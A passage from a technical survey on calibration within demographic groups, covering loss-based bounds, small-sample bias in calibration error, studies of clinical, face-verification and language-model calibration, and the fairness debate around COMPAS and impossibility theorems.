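The theorem does not contradict the limit for group-blind predictors, because the benchmark knows the group. Liu and colleagues split the excess squared loss of a trained score into three parts. The first is the shortfall from the best score of the chosen type, such as the best logistic regression, and it shrinks with more training data. The second is the shortfall of that best score from the ideal score based on $X$ alone, and a more flexible type of model reduces it. The third is

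$$E_X\bigl[\text{Var}_A(f^B \mid X)\bigr],$$

which measures how much the true risk still varies between groups among people with the same inputs. Neither more data nor a better model reduces this part. It is zero if the inputs determine the group, or if the group adds nothing to them.

The two results are consistent in the skin clinic example, where 15 percent of lesions are malignant in one group and 5 percent in the other. If the inputs contain no useful information, the best group-blind score is 0.10 for everyone. The true risk differs from this score by 0.05 in each group, so the third part is 0.05² = 0.0025. Its square root, 0.05, is the calibration gap. The bound for squared loss therefore equals the error that the impossibility proof requires.

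Liu and colleagues also prove that the square root is unavoidable in general. In their example, the inputs are points on a circle, and the probability of a positive outcome rises steadily from 1/4 to 3/4 along a direction the model has to learn. A line through the centre divides the circle into two groups. If the model gets the direction slightly wrong, its excess loss grows with the square of the angular error, while its calibration gap grows linearly. With $n$ training examples, the excess loss is of order $1/n$ and the gap is of order $1/\sqrt{n}$. No other learning method that produces scores of the same form does substantially better in the worst case.

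In a variant where the smallest group makes up a fraction $p$ of the population, the gap with $n$ examples is of order $1/\sqrt{pn}$. Ignoring constants, the gap with 10,000 examples is about 0.01 for a large group but about 0.1 for one with 1 percent of the population.

### More than two classes

The short proof also works for whole probability vectors, with the Brier score as the loss. The average straight-line distance between the vector and the class frequencies within the group is then at most the square root of the excess Brier score. *On Calibration in Multi-Distribution Learning* makes the similar but less formal point that minimising a proper loss (one that true probabilities minimise on average) favours a predictor that is calibrated for the chosen grouping.

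But a low loss is limited evidence of strong group-wise calibration. In the constructed example with women and men, the classifier shifts 0.1 of probability from one class to another in every prediction. If the inputs contain no further information, its Brier score is 0.54 in each group, while a classifier that reported the true frequencies would score 0.52. Few developers would suspect from this small difference that the predicted probabilities were wrong for every person.

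### The experiments of Liu and colleagues

Liu and colleagues tested their theory on two data sets with binary outcomes. The first, Adult, contains 14 demographic features of 48,842 people, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They trained a logistic regression on 80 percent of the data, divided its scores into ten bands, and, within each band, compared the share of high earners between women and men and between racial groups.

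The 95 percent confidence intervals of the groups overlapped in every band. They still overlapped when the model was trained without the group attribute, though calibration was slightly worse. The intervals also overlapped in most or all bands for groups defined by age, education, type of employer and working hours, and for combinations of race and gender.

As the theorem predicts, the gap in sufficiency rose and fell with the loss. More training data reduced both, and for race the gap approached zero. Both rose when Liu and colleagues restricted the model by removing features or penalising large weights more heavily.

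The second data set covers 7,214 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and includes seven features for predicting whether they would reoffend within two years. The scores were largely calibrated by gender, race and age, except in bands with too few people to judge. The gap for race again fell with more data, while the gap for gender stayed at about 0.03. Some of that gap may be noise, as with any binned estimate.

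These results support the theorem's main prediction, but overlapping intervals are a lenient test. Two 95 percent intervals can overlap even when the difference between the groups is statistically significant. The intervals are also widest for the smallest groups, where the theory predicts the largest errors. The reported gaps measure sufficiency, so they would not detect a score that was wrong by the same amount in every group.

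The theorem cannot replace such checks, because the ideal score's loss is unknown for real data. A developer can see that a model's loss has stopped falling but can't tell whether the remaining loss comes from unpredictable outcomes or from information about a group that is missing from the inputs.

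## Measured differences in calibration between groups

The usual measures of calibration give larger errors in smaller groups, even when a classifier is equally well calibrated for every group.

### Why small groups look worse

Suppose a classifier gives a probability of 0.5 to 25 women and 2,500 men, and the true frequency is 0.5 in both groups. The observed frequency varies by chance with a standard deviation of $0.5/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.1 for the women and 0.01 for the men. The ECE is computed from the absolute size of each gap, so chance gaps in either direction increase it. The average size of a chance gap is about 0.8 standard deviations, or 0.08 for the women and 0.008 for the men. An auditor would on average measure ten times as much error among the women, although the classifier is perfectly calibrated for both groups.

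Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries*, call this "folding", because taking the absolute value folds the negative half of the distribution onto the positive half. If the true gap is $e$ and the standard deviation of its estimate is $\sigma$, the average measured gap is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;e^{-e^2/2\sigma^2} + e\,\bigl[2\Phi(e/\sigma) - 1\bigr],$$

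where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a true gap of 0.05 in both groups, the average measured gap is about 0.09 for the women and 0.05 for the men. The bias is largest when calibration is good and almost vanishes once the true gap exceeds two standard deviations.

The effect is large enough to mislead in practice. Sadatsafavi and colleagues predicted death within 30 days using data from GUSTO-I, a trial of 40,830 heart attack patients. They fitted one model to 8,830 patients and a poorer one to 500, then tested both on samples of different sizes from the remaining 32,000. The table shows the average gap between predicted and observed risk, in percentage points.

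| Patients tested | Better model, measured | Better model, corrected | Poorer model, measured | Poorer model, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.30 | 0.67 | 1.94 | 1.44 |
| 2,000 | 0.71 | 0.41 | 1.70 | 1.55 |
| 8,000 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 1.64 | 1.60 |
| 32,000 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 1.59 | 1.58 |

The better model's error appears to triple when the sample shrinks to 500, where even a perfectly calibrated model would have a measured error of about 1.20 points. The correction assumes that the true curve of errors is a scaled-down copy of the measured one, and finds the scale at which noise would produce the measured average. It removes much of the bias, but in simulations it sometimes overcorrected when the true error was larger.

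### Measures for comparing groups

Squared gaps are easier to correct because their average is $e^2 + \sigma^2$, so subtracting an estimate of $\sigma^2$ removes the bias. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) combines this correction with a search for the largest number of bins at which the observed frequency still rises with the prediction. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) compared seven estimators on data simulated from image classifiers and found that one using this kind of search was the least biased.

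The 2023 paper also recommends reporting an interval for each group. It draws 200 samples with replacement from the group's test data, computes the error in each, and reports the range of the middle 95 percent of those errors. This resampling shows how uncertain an error is but does not remove the bias. Sadatsafavi and colleagues note that each new sample is also subject to folding, and that without a correction the interval can never include zero.

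Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring multi-calibration*, avoid bins altogether with a measure based on the Kuiper statistic. For each group $k$, they sort the $n_k$ people by predicted probability and find the unbroken stretch of people over which the differences between outcomes and predictions add up to the largest total:

$$D_k = \max_{p \le q}\,\left|\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{m=p}^{q}(R_m - S_m)\right|$$

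Here $S_m$ is the predicted probability and $R_m$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. They then compare $D_k$ with $\sigma_k$, the standard deviation that chance alone would give the total over the whole group, and report the worst case:

$$M = \max_k\; D_k\,\frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma_k}, \qquad \sigma_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sqrt{\sum_m S_m(1 - S_m)}$$

Group 0 is the whole population.

A test on census data shows why the weighting matters. Guy and colleagues predicted which of 134,094 Californian households had a tablet computer, and split the households at random by characteristics such as county and number of vehicles to form many groups, some very small. Without the weighting, recalibration appeared to do harm, raising the largest $D_k$ from 0.41 to 0.53, though chance alone would give about 0.2 in groups that small. With the weighting, the measure fell from 0.057 to 0.017 after recalibration.

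The weighting makes $M$ understate large miscalibration in small groups, as Guy and colleagues acknowledge. For a group with 1 percent of the population, $\sigma_0/\sigma_k$ is about 0.1, so a severe error of 0.3 counts as only 0.03. A fairness auditor therefore needs each group's $D_k$ and its chance level as well as the maximum.

Some measures compare groups with each other instead of with the predictions. *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction* (2020) defines a relative calibration error, which compares a group's event rate with the population's at the same predicted risk. This error therefore measures sufficiency rather than group-wise calibration. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* uses a signed difference between two groups, which can be zero even when the groups differ at every score, because differences in opposite directions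 cancel.

### Clinical and criminal-justice risk scores

Even a well-chosen measure gives uncertain results when there is too little data. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* predicted which of 4,652 young offenders in Catalonia would reoffend within five years. The study used a fifth of them as a test set and formed 41 groups of at least 100 people from it by combining sex, age, origin and province. The overall calibration error was below 0.05, but the intervals for small groups were too wide to determine whether the model was fair.

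In a second case, the same paper predicted depression diagnoses from a national registry, with a test set of about 160,000 people and no group smaller than 2,000. The overall error was below 0.01, but the groups that were clearly less well calibrated tended to be small. The measure corrects for most of the sample-size bias, so this is better evidence of a real difference. The result also agrees with Liu and colleagues' theory, in which small groups have the weakest guarantee. Both cases have yes-or-no outcomes, so they test every class.

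*Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* reports that a risk algorithm that ignored race underpredicted the risk of Black participants, and that a version that included race was better calibrated. One cause is that people of different races underreport their family history to different degrees, so the same recorded history can correspond to different risks. Black participants made up 66.1 percent of the half with the highest predicted risk under the version that ignored race, and 74.4 percent under the version that included it. These results again concern a single predicted risk rather than several classes.

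The best-known study of group calibration in medicine, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), shows that measured calibration can depend on the outcome chosen. It examined a commercial score that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care. The sample contained 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one hospital. The score predicted each patient's medical costs in the following year, and the hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile.

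| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average cost in the top 5 percent of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Chronic conditions at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

Black and White patients with the same score had costs that differed by about 5 percent or less, so Obermeyer and colleagues describe the score as well calibrated across races for cost. But at the threshold for selection, Black patients had 26 percent more chronic conditions than White patients with the same score. They also had more severe hypertension, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia.

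The two findings are compatible because the health system spent an average of $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. An accurate prediction of cost therefore understates how ill Black patients are. Obermeyer and colleagues estimate that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. When they trained new models on the same hospital's data, Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group for a model that predicted cost and 26.7 percent for one that predicted chronic conditions. The algorithm's manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*.

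This study's criterion is sufficiency, applied to average outcomes. It tests neither weak nor strong calibration, because both concern classes and cost is an amount. Outcomes can be misleading with classes too, as in the earlier example of arrest records.

### Skin lesions and faces

Ricci Lara, Mosquera and colleagues (2023) show how group size can create an apparent disparity in calibration in *Towards unraveling calibration biases in medical image analysis*. They trained a network to tell malignant from benign skin lesions, using 2,298 Brazilian photographs. Among the 1,494 with a recorded skin tone, light-skinned cases outnumbered dark-skinned ones by about 20 to 1.

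Over 25 random splits of the data, the network distinguished malignant from benign lesions about equally well in both groups, but several calibration measures, including the ECE, appeared to show better calibration on light skin. The difference disappeared when Ricci Lara and colleagues cut the light-skinned test set to the size of the dark-skinned one. This could also have happened because smaller samples make any difference harder to detect. They therefore simulated a million predictions with known probabilities, and found that a smaller test set raised the ECE of a perfectly calibrated classifier but barely changed the calibration part of the Brier score.

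Ricci Lara and colleagues' result does not show that the network was equally well calibrated for both skin tones. The data included only about 70 dark-skinned cases, so each test set probably contained about 14, too few to reveal any but a very large difference. The researchers also merged six diagnoses into two classes before training, so they tested calibration only for the probability of malignancy.

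Studies of face verification have far more data. The task is to decide whether two photographs show the same person, so the two classes are again "match" and "no match". *FairCal* (Salvador, Cairns and colleagues, 2022) recalibrated the similarity scores of three networks on all pairs of photographs together, then measured the calibration error in each group. It used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov error, which resembles the Kuiper statistic and needs no bins. Of its two datasets, RFW has 23,541 pairs from four ethnic groups, and BFW has 890,347 pairs and records both ethnicity and sex.

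| Network and dataset | Average error over the groups (%) | Largest deviation of a group from the average |
|---|---|---|
| FaceNet (VGGFace2), RFW | 6.37 | 5.73 |
| FaceNet (Webface), RFW | 5.55 | 4.97 |
| FaceNet (Webface), BFW | 6.77 | 5.96 |
| ArcFace, BFW | 2.57 | 2.94 |

Chance cannot explain errors of this size. If the four groups in RFW are about equally large, each has about 1,200 pairs in a test fold, and chance alone would produce an error of less than 2 percent. ArcFace was the most accurate network and had the lowest average error, but the error in at least one group differed from that average by more than the average itself. Since an error cannot be negative, that group's error must have been more than twice the average, about 5.5 percent.

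Recalibrating on everyone together did not help because the same similarity score corresponds to different probabilities of a match in different groups. In one comparison, Salvador and colleagues set a single threshold on the original scores so that 5 percent of all non-matching pairs passed as matches. At that threshold, Black people were 15 times as likely as white people to be falsely matched.

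### Language models in different languages

The largest recorded differences in calibration on multiple-choice questions are between languages. *Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests eight families of language models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on human-translated questions in more than 100 languages, and measures weak calibration within each language. The table shows the ECE on MMMLU, a set of questions in 15 languages.

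| Model | English (%) | Average of other languages (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3 | 4.6 | 23.1 | 18.5 |
| DeepSeek | 9.1 | 26.2 | 17.1 |
| Mistral | 23.9 | 34.2 | 10.3 |
| Phi | 20.5 | 27.1 | 6.6 |
| Aya | 20.7 | 26.8 | 6.1 |
| Qwen2.5 | 15.8 | 21.2 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3 | 12.1 | 13.7 | 1.6 |
| Olmo3 | 28.7 | 27.2 | −1.4 |

Small samples do not explain these results. The accuracies are all multiples of 0.1 percent, which suggests about 1,000 questions per language. With ten bins, a perfectly calibrated model would then show an error of at most about 4 points by chance. LLaMA3's error is barely above that level in English but far above it on average in other languages.

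LLaMA3's calibration error ranges from 8.2 percent in Yoruba, the lowest outside English, to 41.9 percent in Chinese. The model answered only 27.4 percent of the Yoruba questions correctly, little better than guessing among four options, but its calibration error was low because its confidence was also low.

The Chinese figure is doubtful because it seems inconsistent with the reported Brier score of 0.20. An ECE of 41.9 percent implies a calibration loss of at least 0.18 in the Brier score. Accuracy was 23.1 percent and confidence hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones, so the refinement loss should add about another 0.18. At least one of these figures is therefore probably wrong or was computed with a different definition. Without Chinese, the average for the other languages is still about 22 percent, so the contrast with English does not depend on the Chinese figure.

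The differences between languages seem to be related to the training data. Qwen3's training data covers 119 languages and Qwen2.5's covers 29, and the gap between English and other languages is much smaller for Qwen3. On Belebele, a benchmark with 122 languages, LLaMA3 had worse Brier scores in languages with less text on the web. But Brier scores also worsen when accuracy falls, so this correlation does not show that calibration itself was worse.

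Zhou and colleagues also measured confidence at the models' intermediate layers. In English, calibration improved up to the final layer. In most other languages it was best a little earlier, from about the 24th of LLaMA3's 32 layers. They suggest that training centred on English adapts the final layers to English at the expense of other languages.

### Language models and demographic groups

Studies of demographic groups have mostly changed the wording of a question or the role a model plays. *Calibrated?* (2026) inserted irrelevant mentions of sexual orientation or religion into medical questions. Most models became less accurate, and their confidence became less reliable even when accuracy changed little. The decline was usually greater when a question combined several such mentions. GPT-5.1 was the most robust model, but its calibration worsened significantly when the text described someone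 as homosexual.

This design uses the same questions with and without the cue, so their number and difficulty cannot explain the difference, as they could in an ordinary group comparison. It tests confidence in the model's answer, measured by how much repeated answers agree in meaning, but does not test the probabilities of the other options.

*Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) asked models to answer as people of different races, genders and ages. Accuracy hardly changed, but the models' stated confidence did. LLaMA and Claude models were underconfident in every role, while GPT-4o stated nearly the same confidence across roles. This shows that a stereotype can affect stated confidence, but not whether the models are less well calibrated for actual users from those groups.

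Small samples are a problem here too. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) derives a measure of gender bias from calibration errors on WinoBias, a set of 771 sentences. The average ECE was 0.263 in repeated random subsets of 50 sentences and 0.240 in subsets of 500. This upward bias is small because the true error is large. But with 50 sentences the standard deviation was 0.038, so the ECEs of two groups of that size could differ by 0.1 through chance alone. The standard deviation reported for 500 sentences, 0.008, understates the variation to expect in new data, because subsets of 500 drawn from 771 sentences largely overlap. For new sentences it would be about 0.013.

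### Groups that no one named in advance

A sensitive attribute may not coincide with the inputs on which a classifier fails. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore estimate the calibration error at each input directly. If $f(X)$ is the model's confidence and $Y$ is 1 when its answer is correct and 0 otherwise, they estimate

$$\delta(x) = E\bigl[Y - f(X) \,\bigm|\, X = x\bigr],$$

which is negative where the model is overconfident and positive where it is underconfident.

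The method arranges the inputs so that the average error among neighbours is as far from zero as possible, in either direction. A penalty on arrangements that leave examples with too few neighbours stops it from isolating every example, which would make chance outcomes look like patterns.

The first test of the method used 10,000 artificial examples in three clusters. The true log odds of a correct prediction were 1 below, equal to, or 1 above those implied by the confidence, depending on the cluster. At a confidence of 0.5, the true accuracies in the clusters are therefore 0.27, 0.5 and 0.73. If the clusters are equally large, these average to 0.5, so an ordinary reliability diagram shows no error at that confidence. The method was not given the clusters, but its estimated errors had a correlation of 0.95 with the true errors on test data. It worked less well when the errors were small and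 changed quickly from one region to the next.

The method found the patterns described earlier in many combinations of language model and benchmark. These results concern a single confidence score per question. They also group questions by kind, so a fairness audit would still have to find out which people ask the questions on which a model is overconfident.

*A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (Neher and Wolfson, 2026) looks for patient subgroups in which clinical risk models perform differently, with a focus on calibration. *On the Role of Calibration in Benchmarking Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) applies a test by Feng and colleagues to skin-cancer detection. The test checks all subgroups in the audit data for miscalibration, instead of a short list fixed beforehand. The paper calls it a test for "strong calibration", by which it means that the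 predicted risk of one event is right in every subgroup, not that a whole probability vector is calibrated.

### Confidence, one probability or the whole vector

The table shows which probabilities the main studies compared with outcomes.

| Study | Groups | Outcome | What it tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* | Combinations of demographic attributes | Two classes | Probability of the event |
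| *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* | Race | Disease risk | Probability of the event |
| Obermeyer and colleagues | Race | Amount of money | Predicted cost |
| Ricci Lara and colleagues | Skin tone | Two classes, merged from six | Probability of malignancy |
| Salvador and colleagues | Ethnicity and sex | Two classes | Probability of a match |
| Zhou and colleagues | Language | Multiple choice | Confidence only |
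| *Calibrated?* | Identity cues in the question | Multiple choice | Confidence only |
| *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* | Roles the model plays | Right or wrong answer | Confidence only |
| Kobalczyk and van der Schaar | Learned from the data | Right or wrong answer | Confidence only |

With two classes, checking whether the event's probability is calibrated in each group tests strong group-wise calibration. None of these studies measured strong, or even class-wise, calibration within groups for three or more classes, so the evidence that calibration differs between groups comes from two-class problems and measurements of confidence calibration. It does not show how often a classifier's confidence is calibrated for both women and men while its probabilities for the other classes are miscalibrated for one of them.

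Lack of data is one likely reason. A classifier that reports probabilities for the six diagnoses in the Brazilian skin dataset, rounded to tenths, has 3,003 possible predictions, while the dataset contains about 70 images of dark skin. The kernel test of Widmann and colleagues does not need repeated predictions, and its unbiased estimate would not make small groups look worse. But a test set with 14 dark-skinned cases gives it only 91 pairs to compare, so the test could distinguish only a very large error from chance.

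## Calibration within groups as a standard of fairness

Many researchers regard group-wise calibration as a requirement of fairness as well as accuracy. Kleinberg and colleagues give the usual reason, which is that scores should "mean what they claim to mean" in every group. The argument has three steps:

1. A score should mean the same thing for everyone who receives it.
2. People who use scores apply one threshold to everyone.
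3. If a score corresponds to different risks in different groups, they will therefore treat people with the same risk differently because of their group.

Suppose a judge detains every defendant with a risk score of at least 0.5, and a score of 0.5 corresponds to a 50 percent risk for men but a 35 percent risk for women. The judge detains some women who are less dangerous than men who go free. A judge who knows this has a reason to correct for it by considering the defendant's sex. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, describe the same incentive to consider race and call it highly undesirable.

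Strictly, the argument supports only sufficiency, the looser condition that people with the same score have the same risk in every group. Scores that are equally wrong for both groups favour neither group. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, acknowledges that fairness may require no more than sufficiency.

With three or more classes, a prediction has to mean the same thing for each group in every respect that matters to its users. Someone who only decides whether to accept the predicted class needs the confidence to be equally reliable across groups, but a doctor choosing a treatment needs more than that. In the earlier betting example, the classifier passed every weaker check for both sexes, yet a treatment with the same payoffs would have benefited men more than twice as much as women. For users with varied stakes, the argument therefore applies to the whole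 probability vector.

### What a score means for one person

Hu objects that group-wise calibration cannot determine what a score means for an individual, because everyone belongs to many groups. In Hu's example, everyone in eight equally large groups has a score of 8, meaning a risk of 80 percent. The table shows how often the predicted outcome occurs in each group.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
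| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% |

The score is calibrated by race and by age, since the outcome occurs for 80 percent of Black people and 80 percent of white people, and for 80 percent of 35-year-olds and 80 percent of 20-year-olds. But it occurs for 92.5 percent of men and only 67.5 percent of women. Emily, a white woman of 20, has a risk of 80 percent if we consider her race alone or her age alone, 67.5 percent if we consider her sex alone, and 70 percent if we consider all three.

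Philosophers call the choice between such figures the reference class problem. Hu argues that we can use calibration by race to interpret Emily's score only if race is the right reference class for her. Anyone who knew the right class for each person could look up that person's risk directly and would not need calibration's guarantee.

This is a strong objection to the claim that equal scores imply equal risks for individuals, but a weaker one to a claim about averages. If a score overstates women's risk, decisions that rely on it still harm women as a group.

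### When miscalibration makes a group worse off

*Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (Loi and Heitz, 2022) tests the argument on two cases. It uses the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's definition of discrimination, under which discrimination normally has to make members of a socially salient group worse off than others.

In one example, Ann and Bob use a film recommender. Watching a film is worth 1 to them if they enjoy it and −1 if they do not, so a film they enjoy with probability $p$ is worth $2p - 1$ on average, and they should watch it if $p$ is above 0.5. Ann's scores are calibrated, but Bob's are not, and he does not know it. If he receives a score of 0.6 for films he enjoys 40 percent of the time, he watches them and loses 0.2 per film on average. A recommender that is miscalibrated in this way for men in general makes them worse off than women, so Loi and Heitz conclude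 that it discriminates against men.

Some errors do no harm. A score of 0.9 instead of 0.7 would not change Bob's choice, although it could mislead a man with something better to do. Equal error rates would not be enough to protect men. If men and women receive equally many bad recommendations, but men have a 10 percent chance of enjoying those films and women a 40 percent chance, men lose 0.8 per film on average and women only 0.2.

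In the other case, a judge decides who stays in prison. The judge starts from calibrated scores but uses different thresholds for men and women, so that among prisoners who would not reoffend, the same share of each sex stays in prison. The labels "high risk" and "low risk" then generally correspond to different reoffending rates for men and women. Loi and Heitz find no discrimination, because they count only wrongful detention as a harm and it is equally common for both sexes.

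The judge's case is a limited counterexample, because the labels are miscalibrated but the underlying scores are not. Loi and Heitz reply that the labels are what affect the prisoners. But the argument for calibration assumes that people with the same risk will be treated alike, and the judge treats a man and a woman with the same risk differently. Anyone who thinks different thresholds are fair therefore needs another reason to insist on calibrated labels.

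Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, defend the single threshold. They argue that decision-makers should estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible, using sex or race if necessary, and then treat people with similar risks alike. Such estimates are typically calibrated within groups, but Corbett-Davies and Goel call this "largely incidental" to the approach's appeal. They also allow exceptions where decisions have wider effects, as when a college wants a diverse student body.

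In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen doubts that miscalibration is unfair in itself. He argues that in ordinary settings such as hiring, we do not think a lack of calibration entails unfair bias.

### A test with coins

Hedden tested eleven statistical criteria of fairness by looking for a case where a plainly fair algorithm violates them. In his example, each person receives a coin labelled with its probability of landing heads and is then randomly assigned to one of two rooms. The algorithm reports the number on the label and predicts heads if that number is above 0.5.

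| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 at 0.75, 8 at 0.125 | 10 at 0.6, 10 at 0.4 |
| Coins that land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Wrong predictions among tails | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Wrong predictions among heads | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Correct predictions of heads | 9 of 12 | 6 of 10 |

The algorithm treats nobody unfairly because of their room, and no other algorithm could predict better. Its error rates differ between the rooms even though the base rates are the same. It satisfies calibration within groups but violates the other ten criteria, so Hedden concludes that none of those ten is necessary for fairness.

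This does not prove that calibration is necessary for fairness. Hedden supports that claim by arguing that a score should have the same value as evidence in every group. He also considers a variant with unlabelled coins, where everyone in room A has a coin with a 0.1 chance of heads and everyone in room B has one with a 0.3 chance. A calibrated algorithm then has to take account of which room a person is in. If fairness cannot require both calibration and blindness to group membership, Hedden is inclined to give up the requirement of blindness.

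Hertweck (2023), in *People are not coins*, summarises a reply to Hedden that holds that morally distinct types of prediction call for different fairness constraints. Hedden accepts that race, unlike a room, has been a basis of oppression and affects the features an algorithm uses. But a single clear counterexample is enough to show that a criterion is not always necessary. Such a counterexample leaves open whether equal error rates matter in particular settings, such as criminal justice.

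### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a commercial tool that American courts use in decisions about pretrial release, sentencing and parole. It gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10 for the risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, it rated Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Among those who reoffended, it rated white defendants low-risk nearly twice as often as Black defendants.

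Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both races, and Flores and colleagues replied that each score corresponded to about the same reoffending rate for both. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found that both sides were right about the data, which covered 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants in Broward County, Florida. The scores were approximately calibrated by race, but the error rates differed at every cutoff she examined. Scores from 1 to 10 are not probabilities, so "calibrated" here means sufficiency.

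### The conflict in counts

Disagreements like this are unavoidable when base rates differ. The next table shows two constructed groups of 600 people with calibrated scores of 0.8 and 0.2. A decision-maker flags everyone with a score above 0.5.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a score of 0.8 | 300 | 100 |
| People with a score of 0.2 | 300 | 500 |
| Positive outcomes | 240 + 60 = 300 | 80 + 100 = 180 |
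| Base rate | 50% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 60/300 = 20% | 20/420 = 4.8% |
| False negative rate | 60/300 = 20% | 100/180 = 56% |

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people with a negative outcome whom the decision-maker flags. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of people with a positive outcome whom the decision-maker misses. The positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who have a positive outcome, is 80 percent in both groups.

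Chouldechova connects these numbers to the base rate $p$ with an identity:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR}).$$

For group B this gives (0.3/0.7) × (0.2/0.8) × 0.444 = 0.048. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless there are no false positives. In the COMPAS data, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended. With equal PPV and FNR, the false positive rate would be about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants.

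Kleinberg and colleagues prove a similar result for the scores, without any threshold. Group-wise calibration and two balance conditions can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. The balance conditions require the average score to be the same in both groups among people with positive outcomes, and likewise among people with negative outcomes. In the example, the averages are 0.68 and 0.47 for positive outcomes, and 0.32 and 0.23 for negative ones, so neither condition holds.

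Pleiss and colleagues give a short proof. In a calibrated group, the scores add up to the number of positive outcomes. The total score of people with negative outcomes must therefore equal the total amount by which people with positive outcomes fall short of 1. Let $\mu$ be the base rate, $c_{fp}$ the average score for negative outcomes and $c_{fn}$ the average shortfall for positive ones. Then

$$(1-\mu)\,c_{fp} = \mu\,c_{fn}.$$

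If two groups share both averages, they must also share the base rate, unless both averages are zero. Zero averages mean perfect prediction.

The differences in error rates can matter a great deal to the people being classified. If a high-risk label adds 12 months to a sentence, people in group A who would not reoffend serve 2.4 extra months on average, compared with about 0.6 in group B. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) suggests that predictive values tend to matter more to the decision-maker, and error rates more to the people the decision affects.

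Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, argue that unequal error rates are not necessarily a sign of discrimination. In their example, a forecaster predicts the weather for ten winter days a year in advance, giving each day a rain probability of 0.8 in one city and 0.2 in another. It then rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second. The forecasts are excellent, but the mayor of the first city could complain that its sunny days were given four times the rain probability of the second city's sunny days. Nobody could have identified those days in advance. This defence of unequal error rates is weaker where better data would have distinguished the sunny days from the rainy ones.

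### Three or more classes

These theorems concern a yes-or-no outcome, but we can extend them to multi-class predictions by asking a yes-or-no question about each class. Under strong group-wise calibration, each entry of the prediction vector is a calibrated score for its class within each group. The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues then applies to every class whose base rate differs between the groups, unless the classifier predicts that class perfectly. For example, if malignant lesions are more common among men, the average predicted probability of malignancy must differ between the sexes, either among patients with malignant lesions or among patients without them.

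This difference can arise even when the classifier treats similar patients alike. Suppose the classifier always recognises benign lesions but cannot tell precancerous lesions from malignant ones.

| True class | Women | Men | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 80 | 40 | (1, 0, 0) |
| Precancerous | 10 | 30 | (0, 0.5, 0.5) |
| Malignant | 10 | 30 | (0, 0.5, 0.5) |

The classifier is strongly calibrated for both sexes, and patients with the same kind of lesion receive the same prediction whatever their sex. But among patients without malignant lesions, the average predicted probability of malignancy is 5/90 = 0.06 for women and 15/70 = 0.21 for men. The averages differ because more of these men have precancerous lesions.

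A more direct requirement is that people with the same true class should receive each vector equally often in both groups. Under strong group-wise calibration, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(g(X)=v \mid Y=k, A=a) = \frac{v_k\,P(g(X)=v \mid A=a)}{P(Y=k \mid A=a)}.$$

For this to be the same in two groups, the ratio of one group's base rate to the other's must be the same for every class that $v$ gives a positive probability. In the table, precancerous and malignant lesions are both three times as common among men, so the requirement holds. If a vector gives every class a positive probability, as a neural network's usually does, the ratio must be the same for all classes. Since each group's base rates add up to 1, the two groups must then have the same base rates. The conflict therefore still applies to most real classifiers.

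Weak group-wise calibration can be treated as a binary problem in which the outcome is whether the prediction is right, the score is the confidence, and the base rate is the group's accuracy. If a classifier is calibrated in this sense and two groups have different accuracies, its average confidence in right predictions and its average confidence in wrong ones cannot both be the same across the groups. Perfect prediction is not an exception here, because it would make both accuracies 100 percent.

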